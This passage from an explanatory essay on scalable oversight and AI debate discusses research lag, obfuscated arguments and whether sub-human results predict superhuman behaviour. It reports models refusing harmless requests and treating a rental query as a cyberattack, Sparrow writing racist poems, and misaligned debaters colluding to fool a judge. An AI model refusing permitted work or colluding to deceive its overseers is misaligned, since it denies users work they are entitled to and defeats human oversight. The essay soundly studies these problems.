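| Jiang and colleagues | July | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | August | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | October | Claude Opus 4.5 | No |

The newest of these papers, from October, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its debater. Anthropic released that model in November 2025, almost a year before the paper came out, and has since released at least three stronger versions of Opus. The lag is longer for debate training, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is an earlier model and was never Google's strongest.

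The lag can be shorter than this. Khan and colleagues began testing GPT-4-Turbo in November 2023, the month OpenAI released it. Experiments with hundreds of human judges take longer, as does peer review, and these delays matter more when new models appear every few months.

Findings about rebuttals are the most likely to go out of date. Several experiments found that extra turns added little for untrained debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of back-and-forth argument, whereas people can debate for hours and trade dozens of points. If he is right, extra turns may have added little because of the models' limits, and longer debates could become useful once models can sustain them. Longer debates could also give a dishonest debater more room to mislead. Experiments on models that can't sustain a long argument can't show which effect would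 be stronger.

### Can results below human level predict what happens above it?

In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI alignment, debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying he expects superalignment, the problem of making AI safe when it far exceeds human ability, to be out of reach for current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

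Irving told 80,000 Hours that none of the leading laboratories' evidence comes from superintelligent systems, and that he expects some kind of phase shift as models pass human level, so his disagreement doesn't rest on confidence in today's results. By his account, he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, already differed on how well good behaviour would scale when they were at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise, while Irving was less sure.

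One of Irving's reasons comes from his work at DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained Sparrow, a chatbot, to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones should generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but said that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. These two anecdotes show that generalisation can fail in both weak and strong models, but not whether it fails less often as models improve, which is the point in dispute.

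Whether models have passed human level matters for debate, even if they change only gradually. Kenton and colleagues saw from an answer key that accuracy was falling, so they limited the length of their critic's output. Liu, Yu and colleagues read their model's outputs and found that it was refusing harmless requests. Once people can no longer check the answers or understand the outputs, the same failures could go unnoticed.

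Kenton and colleagues expect laboratories to use each generation of AI to judge the training of the next. The gap in ability between the judge and the model it judges would be modest at each step, so experiments with similar gaps, including those on small models, would be more relevant than they first appear. But this only helps if each generation is a reliable judge after training. If one isn't, its errors affect the training of every later generation, and once models surpass humans there is no independent check to catch them.

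Irving wants researchers to find ways to study superintelligence before it exists. Laboratories mainly do this by testing the strongest available models. He also proposes small experiments designed around a problem he expects to appear in systems above human level, and mathematical models of what very capable systems would do.

The discovery of obfuscated arguments shows that the second approach can work. In experiments at OpenAI that used no language models, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed each flaw she found in the rules and tried again, until she reached obfuscated arguments, a problem she couldn't fix. Neither side could locate the error in such an argument, so the honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the liar would reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving believes that any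 method of scalable oversight could run into this problem with superintelligent models.

Irving says that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that a scalable oversight method would work with a superintelligent model. He takes some hope from physics, where engineers can describe a steel beam without describing its atoms, and thinks a theory of alignment might similarly ignore the details of a particular model. But engineers can test their theory by loading a beam until it bends. A theory about superintelligence can't be tested that way until the system exists, and by then a mistake could be very harmful.

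Current debate experiments could easily miss collusion. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and Kenton and colleagues warn that models which were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude. Experiments on small models can't show whether much stronger ones would meet that condition. But researchers could deliberately train small models to collude, as Anthropic planned to train models to deceive, and test which debate rules make collusion hard to sustain.
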